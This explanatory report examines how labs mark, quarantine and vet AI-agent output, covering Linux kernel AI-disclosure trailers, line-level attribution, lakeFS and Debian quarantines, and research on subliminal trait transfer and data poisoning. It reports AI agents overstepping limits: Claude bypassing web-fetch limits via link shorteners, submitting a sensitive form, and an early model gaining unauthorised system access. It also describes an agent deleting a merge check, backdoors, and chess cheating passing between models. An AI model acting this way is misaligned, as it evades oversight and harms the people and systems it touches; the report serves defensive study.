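For code, the simplest mark is a commit trailer. A commit is a saved set of changes in git, the version-control program that most software projects use, and a trailer is a labelled line at the end of the commit's description. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have long added a "Signed-off-by" trailer to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify it. It requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The trailer establishes who is answerable for the change, but it involves no cryptography, so anyone could type it.

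In early 2026 the project added a second trailer, "Assisted-by", for changes made with AI help. It originally named the AI tool and the model version. In July the maintainer Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that this had turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies, and proposed writing only "Assisted-by: LLM", which would still prompt reviewers to look carefully. Another developer, Theodore Ts'o, quoted in Carvalho Chehab (2026), pointed out that some contributors use unreleased models whose names are secret. By September the documentation used the shorter form.

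This removed the part of the mark most useful for tracing faults. Suppose one version of a model turns out to make subtle mistakes in code that manages memory. With the original trailer, a maintainer could search for that version and list the changes to recheck, but a search for "LLM" returns every tagged change. In the discussion that followed the patch by Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, one suggestion was to have the agent add what it had been used for, such as design, code generation or tests. This would help reviewers but still wouldn't identify the model.

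The bigger problem was that few people used the tag. In an earlier message, Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of version 7.2, about 5% of the total. For version 7.3 the share was about 10%, or 1,884 of 18,533 changes, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. If roughly 90% of changes were also AI-assisted, only about one in nine of those had a tag.

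Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Corbet also mentions at least one maintainer who removed contributors' tags before accepting a change.

On 8 October 2026 the kernel's maintainers agreed at their annual summit to drop the requirement. A developer posted the edit to the documentation the next day, but it had not been merged by the middle of the month, as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) noted. Contributors must still sign off on their code and answer for every line. Maintainers still want to know how a change came about, but suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes.

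A cover letter isn't part of the code's history, so somebody who later investigates a faulty line would have to find the right email in the mailing list's archive and hope the contributor had mentioned AI. For this reason, LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily know whether AI-generated code caused them.

### Records for each line, and how they get lost

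A trailer applies to a whole commit, which may mix a person's work with an agent's. The command git blame shows who last changed each line, but it can't show whether the change came from a human, an AI or both, as the software consultancy Thoughtworks notes in *Agent Trace* (2026). The coding-tool company Cursor has proposed an open specification, also called Agent Trace, for recording this information. According to Cursor's *Agent Trace*, the specification aims to provide a format that any tool can read and write, with attribution down to the single line. Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams when it assessed the specification in April 2026.

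Morph's *Agent Trace*, a guide from a company that sells coding tools, lists what goes into a record. It covers one or more files, and for each range of lines it stores:

- whether a human, an AI, both or an unknown party wrote the lines
- which model was involved
- a link to the conversation that produced them
- a hash of the lines, so that software can recognise them after they move to another file

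The conversation link is useful in a recall because an investigator can see what the agent had read before it wrote the faulty code. The hash can be used to find moved code, but unlike the hashes in an attestation, it can't help prove that a record is genuine. Agent Trace uses Murmur3, which is fast but not designed to withstand attack, so someone could deliberately construct different code with the same hash.

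Each of these marks can get lost during ordinary work. Suppose an agent writes a 40-line function and a programmer then edits 12 of the lines. If the programmer commits the result under their own name and leaves out the trailer, git blame will attribute all 40 lines to them. A line-level record can keep the other 28 marked as the agent's. But if an automatic formatter then changes the spacing on every line, hashes of the exact text will no longer match, even though the program works as before.

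Programmers often squash several small commits into one before adding them to a shared project, which loses information in a different way. If two of five commits had an AI trailer, the person writing the combined message must either omit the trailer, which makes all the work look human, or keep it, which marks the human's work as AI-assisted.

Squashing commits or moving one to a different point in the history also gives the code a new commit ID. Git computes this ID as a hash of the commit's contents, its message and the ID of the commit before it. This makes tampering easy to notice, but any record filed under the old ID loses its connection to the code. *agentdiff*, a tool based on Agent Trace, avoids this by giving each record its own permanent ID and storing git's ID only as extra information.

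*git-ai* and *agent-trace CLI* both store their records in git notes, which are comments attached to a commit but kept apart from it. This keeps the code's history tidy, but git doesn't send or fetch notes by default, so a colleague who copies the project in the usual way gets the code without the records. The version of *git-ai* for individuals keeps transcripts of the AI conversations on the programmer's own computer. If that computer is wiped, the notes will point to transcripts that no longer exist.

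Code is hardest to trace when someone has pasted it into another project without its history. A content hash can still identify the code if the lines are unchanged and the second project can access the first one's records. If a programmer has rewritten the code, the hash will no longer match.

### Guessing from the text

When the marks are missing, people may turn to a detector, a program that estimates from the text whether an AI wrote it. OpenAI reported that a detector it released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written English text in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy.

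Detectors for prose have improved since then, but these figures illustrate how the errors add up. Linux 7.3 had 16,649 changes without a tag. If AI had helped with half of them, and a detector did as well on code as OpenAI's did on prose, the detector would find about 2,160 of the AI-assisted changes, miss about 6,160, and wrongly flag about 750 human ones. Code probably gives a detector fewer clues than prose does, because formatters and project rules make everyone's style more alike.

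Even a perfect detector of AI-written files would be a poor tool for a recall. A lab that has lost confidence in one agent needs to know which files came from that agent, and if AI wrote most of the lab's code, learning that a file is AI-written hardly narrows the search. Detectors may be more useful for checking compliance with marking rules, for example by finding unmarked submissions that a maintainer should ask about.

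### Whether to ban, label or ignore AI use

Software projects disagree about what to do with AI-written contributions. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted them because of poor quality and worries about copyright and licensing. The free operating systems Gentoo and NetBSD adopted restrictions in 2024. NetBSD's rules presume AI-generated code to be tainted and require written approval before anyone adds it.

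A ban on AI-written code is simple to state, but like a label, it depends on people being honest. It also gives people who use AI anyway a stronger reason to hide it. If they do, the project contains AI-written code and has no record of which code that is.

People who favour labels mostly want help with reviewing. Koolstra (2026) quotes a July exchange in which the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman opposed removing the tag because he wanted to know when to review a patch as AI-assisted. He said the tag was already useful for many patches, and that contributors who lied about it were responsible for doing so. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* describes guidance that let maintainers demand extra testing for AI-assisted work, give it lower priority or reject it without a detailed review. These options made the label useful to reviewers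 but also gave contributors a reason to leave it off.

Labels may also matter legally. LPAR notes that the US Copyright Office expects applicants to separate the human-written parts of a work from the AI-generated ones, and concludes that unlabelled AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States. That seems too strong, since people wrote much of the kernel before these tools existed. But a project may have to prove which parts humans wrote, which is a reason to label the AI-generated parts.

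Opponents argue that reviewers should judge the change and not the tool. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in January that documentation would never fix poor AI submissions, because the people who send them don't label them. In October he said that contributors have to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. He also sarcastically told a colleague who wanted clear rules on AI to give up compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run. Jeff Layton, who proposed removing the tag in July, also argued that nobody had made clear what the project would do with the information. Linuxiac reports that by October Kroah-Hartman had come to support dropping the tag.

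This is a sensible way to decide what to accept where the checks on the code are strong. A label that most people omit doesn't help reviewers much, and it puts the extra scrutiny on those who were honest. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, takes a position in between. Its policy, as quoted in a July message to the kernel mailing list, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids AI trailers in commits. Reviewers therefore see the disclosure, but it isn't kept in the code's permanent history, as with disclosures in the kernel's cover letters.

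Both sides are arguing mainly about what a reviewer needs to know before accepting a change. In a recall, somebody has already accepted the change, and people need to find out what else came from the same source. The comparison with compilers supports keeping a record of that source, because a faulty compiler can spoil everything it compiles, and a reproducible build already specifies the compiler's exact version. The kernel project could not collect such information reliably because it receives code from thousands of people whose computers it doesn't control. An AI lab runs its own agents, so it can have the harness record the model, the session and the lines it wrote without relying on anyone to disclose them.

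## Holding unvetted artifacts in quarantine

A quarantine keeps an agent's files out of trusted work until they pass their checks. An accurate, signed record lets a lab look up which files came from an agent, but it doesn't stop a colleague from using one before it has been checked. Each such use adds derived work that someone may later have to trace.

Data engineers and software distributors already run several kinds of quarantine, which differ mainly in what enters, what gets checked, how long an item waits and what releases it.

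| System | What enters | Checks | Waiting time | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lakeFS | New data, on a separate branch | Tests that the owner attaches | None | The tests pass and someone merges the branch |
| Bauplan | Every table that a run writes | Code errors, data tests, the owner's verifier | None | An automatic merge, or a person's approval |
| Debian | Every new package version | Builds, automatic tests, bug reports, a trial move | 2 to 10 days | A program moves it, or the release team overrides the program |
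| PyPI quarantine | A project that administrators suspect | An administrator's review | No fixed time | An administrator clears it |
| npm minimum release age | Every version younger than the user's limit | None | The user's choice | The version reaches the limit |

### Write-audit-publish on data branches

lakeFS is a version-control program for large collections of data. The main branch holds the data that everyone relies on. A user can open another branch cheaply, because lakeFS stores only what changes. In write-audit-publish, the user writes new data to a separate branch, tests audit it there, and a merge into main publishes it. According to Katz, in *lakeFS Hooks*, the purpose is to expose data to its consumers only after making sure that it meets standards for format, schema (a table's columns and their types) and personal information.

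The tests are called hooks. The owner of the data writes an action file that names an event, the branches it applies to and the hooks to run. If a hook fails before a merge, lakeFS aborts the merge. A hook that runs after a merge can raise an alarm, but its failure doesn't undo the merge.

According to the lakeFS documentation, some hooks start a job in Airflow, a program that schedules data pipelines. LakeFS stops waiting as soon as Airflow accepts the job, so the merge can go through before the check has finished. LakeFS also reads the action files from the branch being merged, so an agent that can write anywhere on that branch could delete the check and then request the merge. To prevent this, a lab would have to deny agents write access to the folder that holds the action files.

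Bauplan, a company that builds data systems, applies the same pattern to whole pipelines, in which one program's output table becomes the next program's input. Its product is a lakehouse, which keeps tables as files in cloud storage and lets users query them like a database. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, describe what can go wrong without a quarantine. If an agent's code fails at the third table, the first two are sound in themselves, but a reader may combine the new second table with the old third one. Sheng, Montana and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, set out how Bauplan avoids this:

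1. Bauplan opens a temporary branch from the target branch.
2. The run writes its tables to the temporary branch.
3. Tests run there.
4. If nothing fails, Bauplan merges all the tables at once and deletes the branch. Otherwise the target stays as it was, and people can inspect the failed branch.

When an agent writes the pipeline, the owner can add a verifier, a function that takes a branch and returns yes or no. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) use one to decide whether an agent's branch may reach production. The owner can also withdraw the agent's permission to merge, so that a person has to review every change.

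In Tagliabue and Greco's demonstration, an agent had to repair a pipeline that two incompatible software packages had broken. Success varied greatly between models, and GPT-5-mini failed, but the failures did no harm to production data. That is encouraging, though a repair that visibly fails is easier to catch than a silent bug. On silent bugs, they say only that agents can't push more of them into production than people can. A verifier can miss such bugs because it catches only the faults its author thought to test for.

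### Debian's move from unstable to testing

Every new version of a Debian package first enters a collection called unstable. A program named britney then selects which versions move to testing, the collection that will become the next stable release. According to Debian Wiki's *Debian Testing*, a version must have spent 2 to 10 days in unstable, depending on its urgency, and must have been built for every type of processor that the version in testing supports. It must not introduce new release-critical bugs or make other packages impossible to install.

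Debian's *Solutions to common policy decisions* explains how britney also uses automatic tests. Britney requests that the new version be tried with the packages already in testing, by running its own tests and those of every package that depends on it. If a test that used to pass now fails, britney blocks the move or lengthens the wait, depending on its settings. If the tests pass, it can shorten the wait. The lab in the earlier example could do the equivalent by trying a new version of the cleaning script, S1, with everything that already uses it.

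Since May 2026, Debian's britney tool has blocked new packages whose builds can't be reproduced and existing packages whose builds stop being reproducible (*bits from the release team*, 2026).

Most of these checks look only for things that have got worse. According to Debian's *A short introduction to migrations*, a new version with a fault may generally still move if the version in testing has the same fault. Blocking the new version would hold back its improvements without removing the fault. Copying this rule would be risky for a lab, because a flaw that slipped through once would never block a later version. Britney also ignores a test that has never passed.

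A package's verdict can change until the package moves. If someone reports a serious bug on the fourth day, a pass becomes a fail. People can also overrule britney. The release team's log, Debian (2026), shows that in November the team waived the wait for a security fix to apt, the program that installs Debian's software, and set britney to skip the tests. The team also cut another package's wait to three days to speed up a third package. Each override has a date and usually a reason, which would help anyone who later had to find packages that skipped a check.

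### Holds at PyPI and npm

PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, quarantines projects after publication, when administrators suspect them. A quarantined project disappears from the index that installers read and returns if an administrator clears it (PyPI, 2024). For example, administrators quarantined the library aiocpa in November 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Since August 2025, PyPI has also published each project's status in machine-readable form so that installers can warn their users (PyPI, 2025).

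This limits further spread but doesn't help people who have already installed the package. Once somebody reports a fault in S1, a lab could use the same switch to stop new uses and keep the evidence intact while it investigates.

npm's hold works on the user's side. A user sets a minimum release age, and the installer ignores any version younger than that. Willison (2026) lists how quickly the idea spread: pnpm and Yarn, two other installers for JavaScript, added it in September 2025, Python's pip in January 2026 and npm in February. In npm the setting is off until the user turns it on, and JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* shows that a blocked user gets an error about having found no matching version. pnpm has held new versions for one day by default since its version 11, according to mcollina, in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. Renovate, a tool that updates a project's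 dependencies automatically, has a three-day hold for npm packages in its recommended settings, as Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports.

npm also has a hold for publishers, which GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced. A new version can wait in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This stops a thief who has stolen the password that an automated system uses to publish. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because there the attacker was a maintainer.

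### The Biba rule

All these systems need a rule about who may use what. Kenneth Biba, a computer scientist at the research organisation MITRE, formulated one in the 1970s. Biba's model gives every process *s* and every file *o* an integrity level, *I*, which is higher for things that deserve more trust. It then allows two kinds of access:

*s* may read *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≥ *I*(*s*)

*s* may write to *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≥ *I*(*o*)

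Trusted work may not read from less trusted sources, and less trusted work may not change trusted files. An agent that deletes a lakeFS check from its own branch breaks the second rule if the lab counts the check as a trusted file.

Suppose the lab uses two levels, 0 for quarantine and 1 for trusted work. S1 starts at 0 because an agent wrote it, while the raw data, D0, is at 1. A cleaning run at level 1 can't read S1. A run at level 0 can read both S1 and D0, but it can write only at level 0, so the cleaned dataset, D1, starts in quarantine. The model M1 and everything else descended from S1 are quarantined too, so the report, P, can't cite the result R1 yet.

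A variant of Biba's model lets a process read less trusted files but lowers the process's level when it does. A new artifact then gets the lowest level among its inputs and the process that made it. The calculation is the same as for taint, but it starts when the agent writes S1 rather than when somebody finds the fault.

Agents can therefore keep building inside the quarantine while S1 awaits its check, but their work may be wasted. The path from S1 to the second model, M2, has five artifacts: S1, D1, M1, D2 and M2. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing its own check, the chance that all five pass is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A failure at S1 wastes everything after it, and even a small correction to S1 during vetting means the lab must remake all of that work.

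A waiting period also slows the chain. If the lab holds each of the five artifacts for five days and starts each hold only after releasing the previous artifact, it releases M2 after 25 days. It could instead check all five and release them together.

A quarantine can also fail when someone builds on the artifacts inside it. Sheng and colleagues wrote a formal model of branches and runs in Alloy, a program that searches for small cases in which a design breaks its own rules. In one case it found, a user's run fails after writing its first table, which leaves a temporary branch open. An agent starts a new branch from there, adds some work and merges the result into main. The merge includes the failed run's table, which the user never meant anyone to rely on, and no rule forbade any of the steps.

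Sheng and colleagues consider hiding failed branches, as the database Postgres does with failed transactions. That would prevent anyone from building on a failed branch, but an engineer could no longer fix the second step of a pipeline and continue from the finished first table. Debian takes another approach. According to the Debian Handbook, a package can move into testing only if the packages it depends on are already there or can move with it. A lab could likewise refuse to promote any artifact with an ancestor still in quarantine, using its lineage graph to find the ancestors.

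File access rules don't cover everything an agent does. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and another in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Still, a lab can't quarantine a form after an agent has sent it, so the lab has to approve such actions beforehand or block them. Bauplan, for example, runs agents' code without internet access.

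### How long a hold would have to be

A hold of *h* days catches only the faults that somebody finds within *h* days. If *T* is the time from an artifact's release to the discovery of its fault, the share of faults that the hold catches is the probability that *T* ≤ *h*. Common holds are short compared with the delays in two serious cases:

| Hold or delay | Days |
|---|---|
| pnpm's default hold | 1 |
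| Renovate's recommended hold for npm | 3 |
| Debian's usual hold | 5 |
| Debian's longest hold | 10 |
| Discovery of the xz backdoor | 34 |
| Discovery of an incident with an early Claude Opus 4.6 | roughly 180 to 240 |

Short holds do have a use. mcollina notes that most malicious npm versions are discovered within hours, so a one-day hold filters out crude attacks. According to the Debian Handbook, five days is usually enough to find and report serious problems, which is plausible for a package that crashes.

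The xz backdoor was built to go unnoticed. The first affected version came out on 24 February 2024, and an engineer revealed the backdoor on 29 March. By then the package had passed through a short hold in Debian's unstable collection and into testing. The longer hold before stable kept it out, since stable normally takes in new versions only at a full release, about every two years.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the other delay. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a security test. Anthropic later scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but missed the set that contained this one. It found that set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass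 flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as severe.

The January transcript went unread for months, and waiting alone did not make it safer. Waiting helps when somebody uses or examines the item in the meantime. An engineer found the xz backdoor after noticing slow logins and other odd behaviour on machines running Debian unstable. People who set a minimum release age for packages depend on security firms to scan new releases and on other users to install them immediately. If everybody waited three days, only the security firms would examine a package during that time. A script in a lab's quarantine folder may have no users at all.

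Suppose, purely for illustration, that people find half of the remaining faults every 30 days. The share found within *h* days is then 1 − 2^(−*h*/30). People would find 11% of the faults during a five-day hold and 21% during a ten-day hold. Finding 90% would take about 100 days, a delay few research teams would accept.

A lab can learn more per day by testing a quarantined artifact than by leaving it alone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a release rule for changes that an agent makes to its own prompts, memory or tools. The proposed change is first frozen, and testers then compare it with the current version on data that nobody used to develop it. The change must improve at least one chosen measure by a set margin, must not reduce any protected ability by more than a set amount, and must pass mandatory checks, such as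 limits on permissions. It then goes through a limited trial in real use, so people can notice problems while few others depend on it.

If the agent edits its proposal after seeing the result, the edited proposal needs new test data. Lonkar also adjusts the statistical test for the number of attempts, since a long enough series will produce a pass by chance.

Such strictness takes a lot of data. Lonkar relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For a comparison between two versions with scores from 0 to 1, the number of test questions that guarantees a margin of error *t*, with a chance α of being wrong, is

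*n* = 2 ln(1/α) / *t*²

With *t* = 0.05 and α = 0.05, this gives about 2,400 questions. If the 5% risk is split equally among 1,601 attempts, the number in the August study by Chen and colleagues, each attempt needs about 8,300 questions. That study's test sets for general abilities had 200 to 300 questions. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so a sharper method would need fewer. Lonkar tested the proposal only in a statistical simulation, with no real agent.

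### When artifacts arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose a lab's agents produce 200 artifacts a day and its staff can vet 50. The queue grows by 150 a day, so after 30 days 4,500 artifacts are waiting. If the staff vet the oldest first, the next artifact to arrive will wait 90 days. Each further day of production adds three days to the wait.

Debian's test queue also grew long in 2026, when the project added support for a new type of processor and had to rebuild many packages for every type. Debian asked developers to be patient. That surge was temporary, but the lab's queue would never shrink, and its researchers would soon start asking for exceptions.

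One option is to combine artifacts in groups of ten and run a single test on each group. If 1% of the artifacts are faulty, about 90% of the groups would pass. Testing every member of the failed groups separately would bring the average to about 39 tests a day, within the limit of 50. But if 10% are faulty, about two thirds of the groups would fail, and the same procedure would take about 150 tests a day. Batching also requires a test that fails whenever any member of the group is faulty, and a good artifact may be delayed because another in its group is faulty. It suits scripts that a common set of tests can run, but not written arguments, which someone has to read one by one.

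The staff could instead vet a random sample of 50 and release the other 150 unchecked. If 1% are faulty, two bad artifacts arrive each day and the sample catches one every other day on average. Over 30 days, about 45 bad artifacts would enter trusted work. Sampling is better for judging an agent than for clearing its individual files. If 5% of an agent's scripts are faulty, checking 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad script. If the staff find one, the lab can hold the rest.

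A third option is expiry by default, where the lab deletes whatever nobody has vetted within, say, ten days. This keeps the queue from ever exceeding 2,000 artifacts, but the lab loses 150 artifacts a day, most of which are sound, along with anything that agents have built on them in quarantine. A minimum release age has the opposite default, because the installer accepts a version once it reaches that age, whether or not anyone has checked it. With a ten-day hold of that kind, the lab would still release 150 unchecked artifacts a day, just ten days later.

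Expiry is probably the best default for most agent output, because an agent can often remake a script cheaply and many artifacts are failed attempts that nobody will want. The staff could then spend their 50 daily checks on the artifacts that colleagues ask for, starting with those that the most other work would depend on. Expiry is a poor fit for expensive items such as a large model's weights, which the staff should check first. If colleagues need more than 50 artifacts a day, the lab has to pay for more checking or run fewer agents.

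### A paper withdrawn by prior agreement

A test in scientific publishing used a similar default. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by The AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment and told the reviewers that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. Sakana and the organisers agreed beforehand that Sakana would withdraw any of its three papers that the reviewers accepted.

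One of Sakana's three workshop papers received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, but Sakana withdrew it before publication. Sakana posted all three papers online, where people could study them, but this one never entered the workshop's published record. Sakana used peer review only to evaluate the paper, not to decide whether to publish it.

The precaution was reasonable, given that Sakana's own examination found citation errors in the system's work, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong source. Because everyone had agreed on the outcome in advance, nobody had to argue about whether those errors justified a withdrawal. But the arrangement depended on Sakana identifying its own papers, because a workshop can't quarantine an AI-written paper if it thinks a human wrote it.

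## What inspecting an artifact cannot show

Quarantine checks mostly involve inspecting the artifact itself, by running the script, testing the data or reading the report. These checks find faults that leave a trace in the file. But a model can pick up a bad habit from the model that wrote its training data, even when that data passes every such check. A lab may therefore have to discard a dataset in which nobody can find anything wrong.

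### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The clearest example is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025 and, in a later version, in *Nature*, in 2026. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, generates data that has nothing to do with the trait. A "student" model then trains on the data and picks up the trait anyway. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

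1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every request. It tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators in the right format.
4. They fine-tune the student (train a finished model further) on the remaining lists. The student usually starts as a copy of the same model, and it never sees the system prompt about cats.
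5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with code and written reasoning in place of numbers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replicated the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. Training raised the share of answers in which the student named the cat from 3.1% to 91.1%. Another student, trained on lists from a teacher without the cat prompt, stayed at 2.9%, so training on numbers alone did not produce the effect.

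In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits that would worry a lab more than a harmless preference for an animal. One was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
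| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | Number lists | 23.5% | 0.0% with male names |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Number lists | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

In the chess test, the model plays an engine that it can beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. Students whose teachers did not have the cheating habit tried to tamper in at most 7.3% of games.

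These results show that such transfer is possible, but not how strong it would be in ordinary use. For French and chess, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which hold more information than the text alone. When a student saw only the text, transferring the French backdoor took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the backdoor peaked at 17.0%. The letter-counting students learned from text alone, but their 59.8% accuracy came from a set-up that restricted training to one part of the network. Without that restriction, accuracy rose only to 44.1%.

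### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not between models with different bases. Their theoretical explanation is that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's output on any data tends to move the student in the same direction that training moved the teacher.

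Li and colleagues derive a version of this for a simple case, in which the teacher and the student each take one small step. Let *g* be the direction in which the teacher's training pushed its scores on some task. The student never sees the task and only copies the teacher's output on unrelated inputs. Its own scores on the task then change by approximately

Δ*z* ≈ *c M M*ᵀ *g*

Here *c* is a positive number that depends on the two step sizes. The matrix *M* describes how a change in the unrelated output affects the task scores, and it depends on the weights from which both models started. Multiplying *g* by *M*ᵀ and then by *M* can shrink it or tilt it by up to 90 degrees, but can't reverse it. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's skill or stays where it is. If the models had started from different weights, two unrelated matrices would replace *M* and *M*ᵀ, and the result could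 point in any direction.

The guarantee no longer holds exactly in real training, which takes many steps. Li and colleagues found that each step helped only slightly and unreliably, but the gains added up. They tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student was trained only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It then recognised 75.2% of real digits if it had started from the teacher's weights, and 9.5% if it had not, about the same as guessing.

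The evidence from language models is less consistent. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from another developer on their letter-counting teacher's answers, and its accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some transfer between different models, based on thousands of trials on small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, by a median of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. Between two model families, Pythia and OLMo, the student exceeded every control in 14% of runs, by a median of 2.5 points. That is still more than three times as many runs as chance would plausibly produce. Using a different base model makes transfer much weaker, but a lab shouldn't assume that it prevents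 transfer entirely.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the numbers by replacing each number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, keeping only the teacher's overall frequencies. After this change, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An inspector who knew how often the base model uses each number could therefore notice that the lists were different, but couldn't tell from the frequencies that the difference had to do with elephants.

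Ordinary prose gives an inspector more evidence. In an experiment on what its designers call phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. A second model, told which preference to look for, removed suspicious answers. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including students built on a different base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and models could often identify. A better filter might therefore catch what this one missed.

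### Testing the student instead

If reading the data doesn't settle the matter, a lab could train a model on it and see how the model behaves. This is a better test, but its result depends heavily on how the lab trains and questions the model.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They trained one student model, under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, got meaningful transfer in only one of four models when they used a prompt to give the teacher its trait.

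Feng and colleagues found that subliminal learning also occurs with ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights. This corrected Nief and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on, or adapter. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats. A student trained with ordinary fine-tuning named the cat 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, ordinary fine-tuning also produced strong transfer, which the earlier experiments had used too little data to detect.

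A lab that trained one model on a dataset and saw no harm has tested only that training method and that amount of data. The result could be quite different if a colleague later trains an adapter on the same file.

Some newer tools look for the trait without needing the model to display it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait by comparing the changes in the student's weights with directions that represent words in the base model. It also cites work that recovered a teacher's trait from the dataset, using an automated search over prompts. These methods weaken the claim that inspection can't work at all. But the first method requires training the student, and because it looks for words, it probably suits a favourite animal better than a conditional habit such as answering women in French.

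### What this means for D2

In the example with eleven artifacts, the model M1 generated the dataset D2, and the lab trained M2 on D2 and some human data, H1. Suppose that the fault in the cleaning script, S1, deleted every record in which a person admits to not knowing something, and that M1 learned to bluff as a result. D2 consists of short programs, all of which run correctly. An inspector would approve D2, because nothing in the programs shows whether the model that wrote them bluffs.

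If M1 and M2 started from the same base model, as often happens when a lab fine-tunes its own models, M2 may have learned to bluff too. Nobody has run this exact experiment, and most published experiments use simpler traits. Still, the lab can't establish that D2 is safe by reading it, so the sensible default is to treat it as suspect. Because the lab now knows about the bluffing, it can test M2 for it directly, under several system prompts, but it can't do the same for faults in M1 that nobody has discovered yet.

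### Small amounts and dilution

Suspect data can compromise a model even when it is a tiny part of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

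Spot checks would rarely find so few planted documents. If the clean documents were about as long as the planted ones, the largest model trained on about 155 million documents, and an inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing even one planted document. The small share of corrupted rows in D1 (500 rows, or 0.05% of the file) is only weak evidence that they are harmless. However, Souly and colleagues designed their documents to do harm, and 500 scattered accidental errors probably have much less effect than 500 examples that all teach a model the same thing.

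Adding clean data may not help either. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model that always answers in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean lists for other users answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the 5,000 lists did not have this effect, and neither did adding general instruction data. The student seems to have learned from the clean lists that the name distinguished the German teacher's work.

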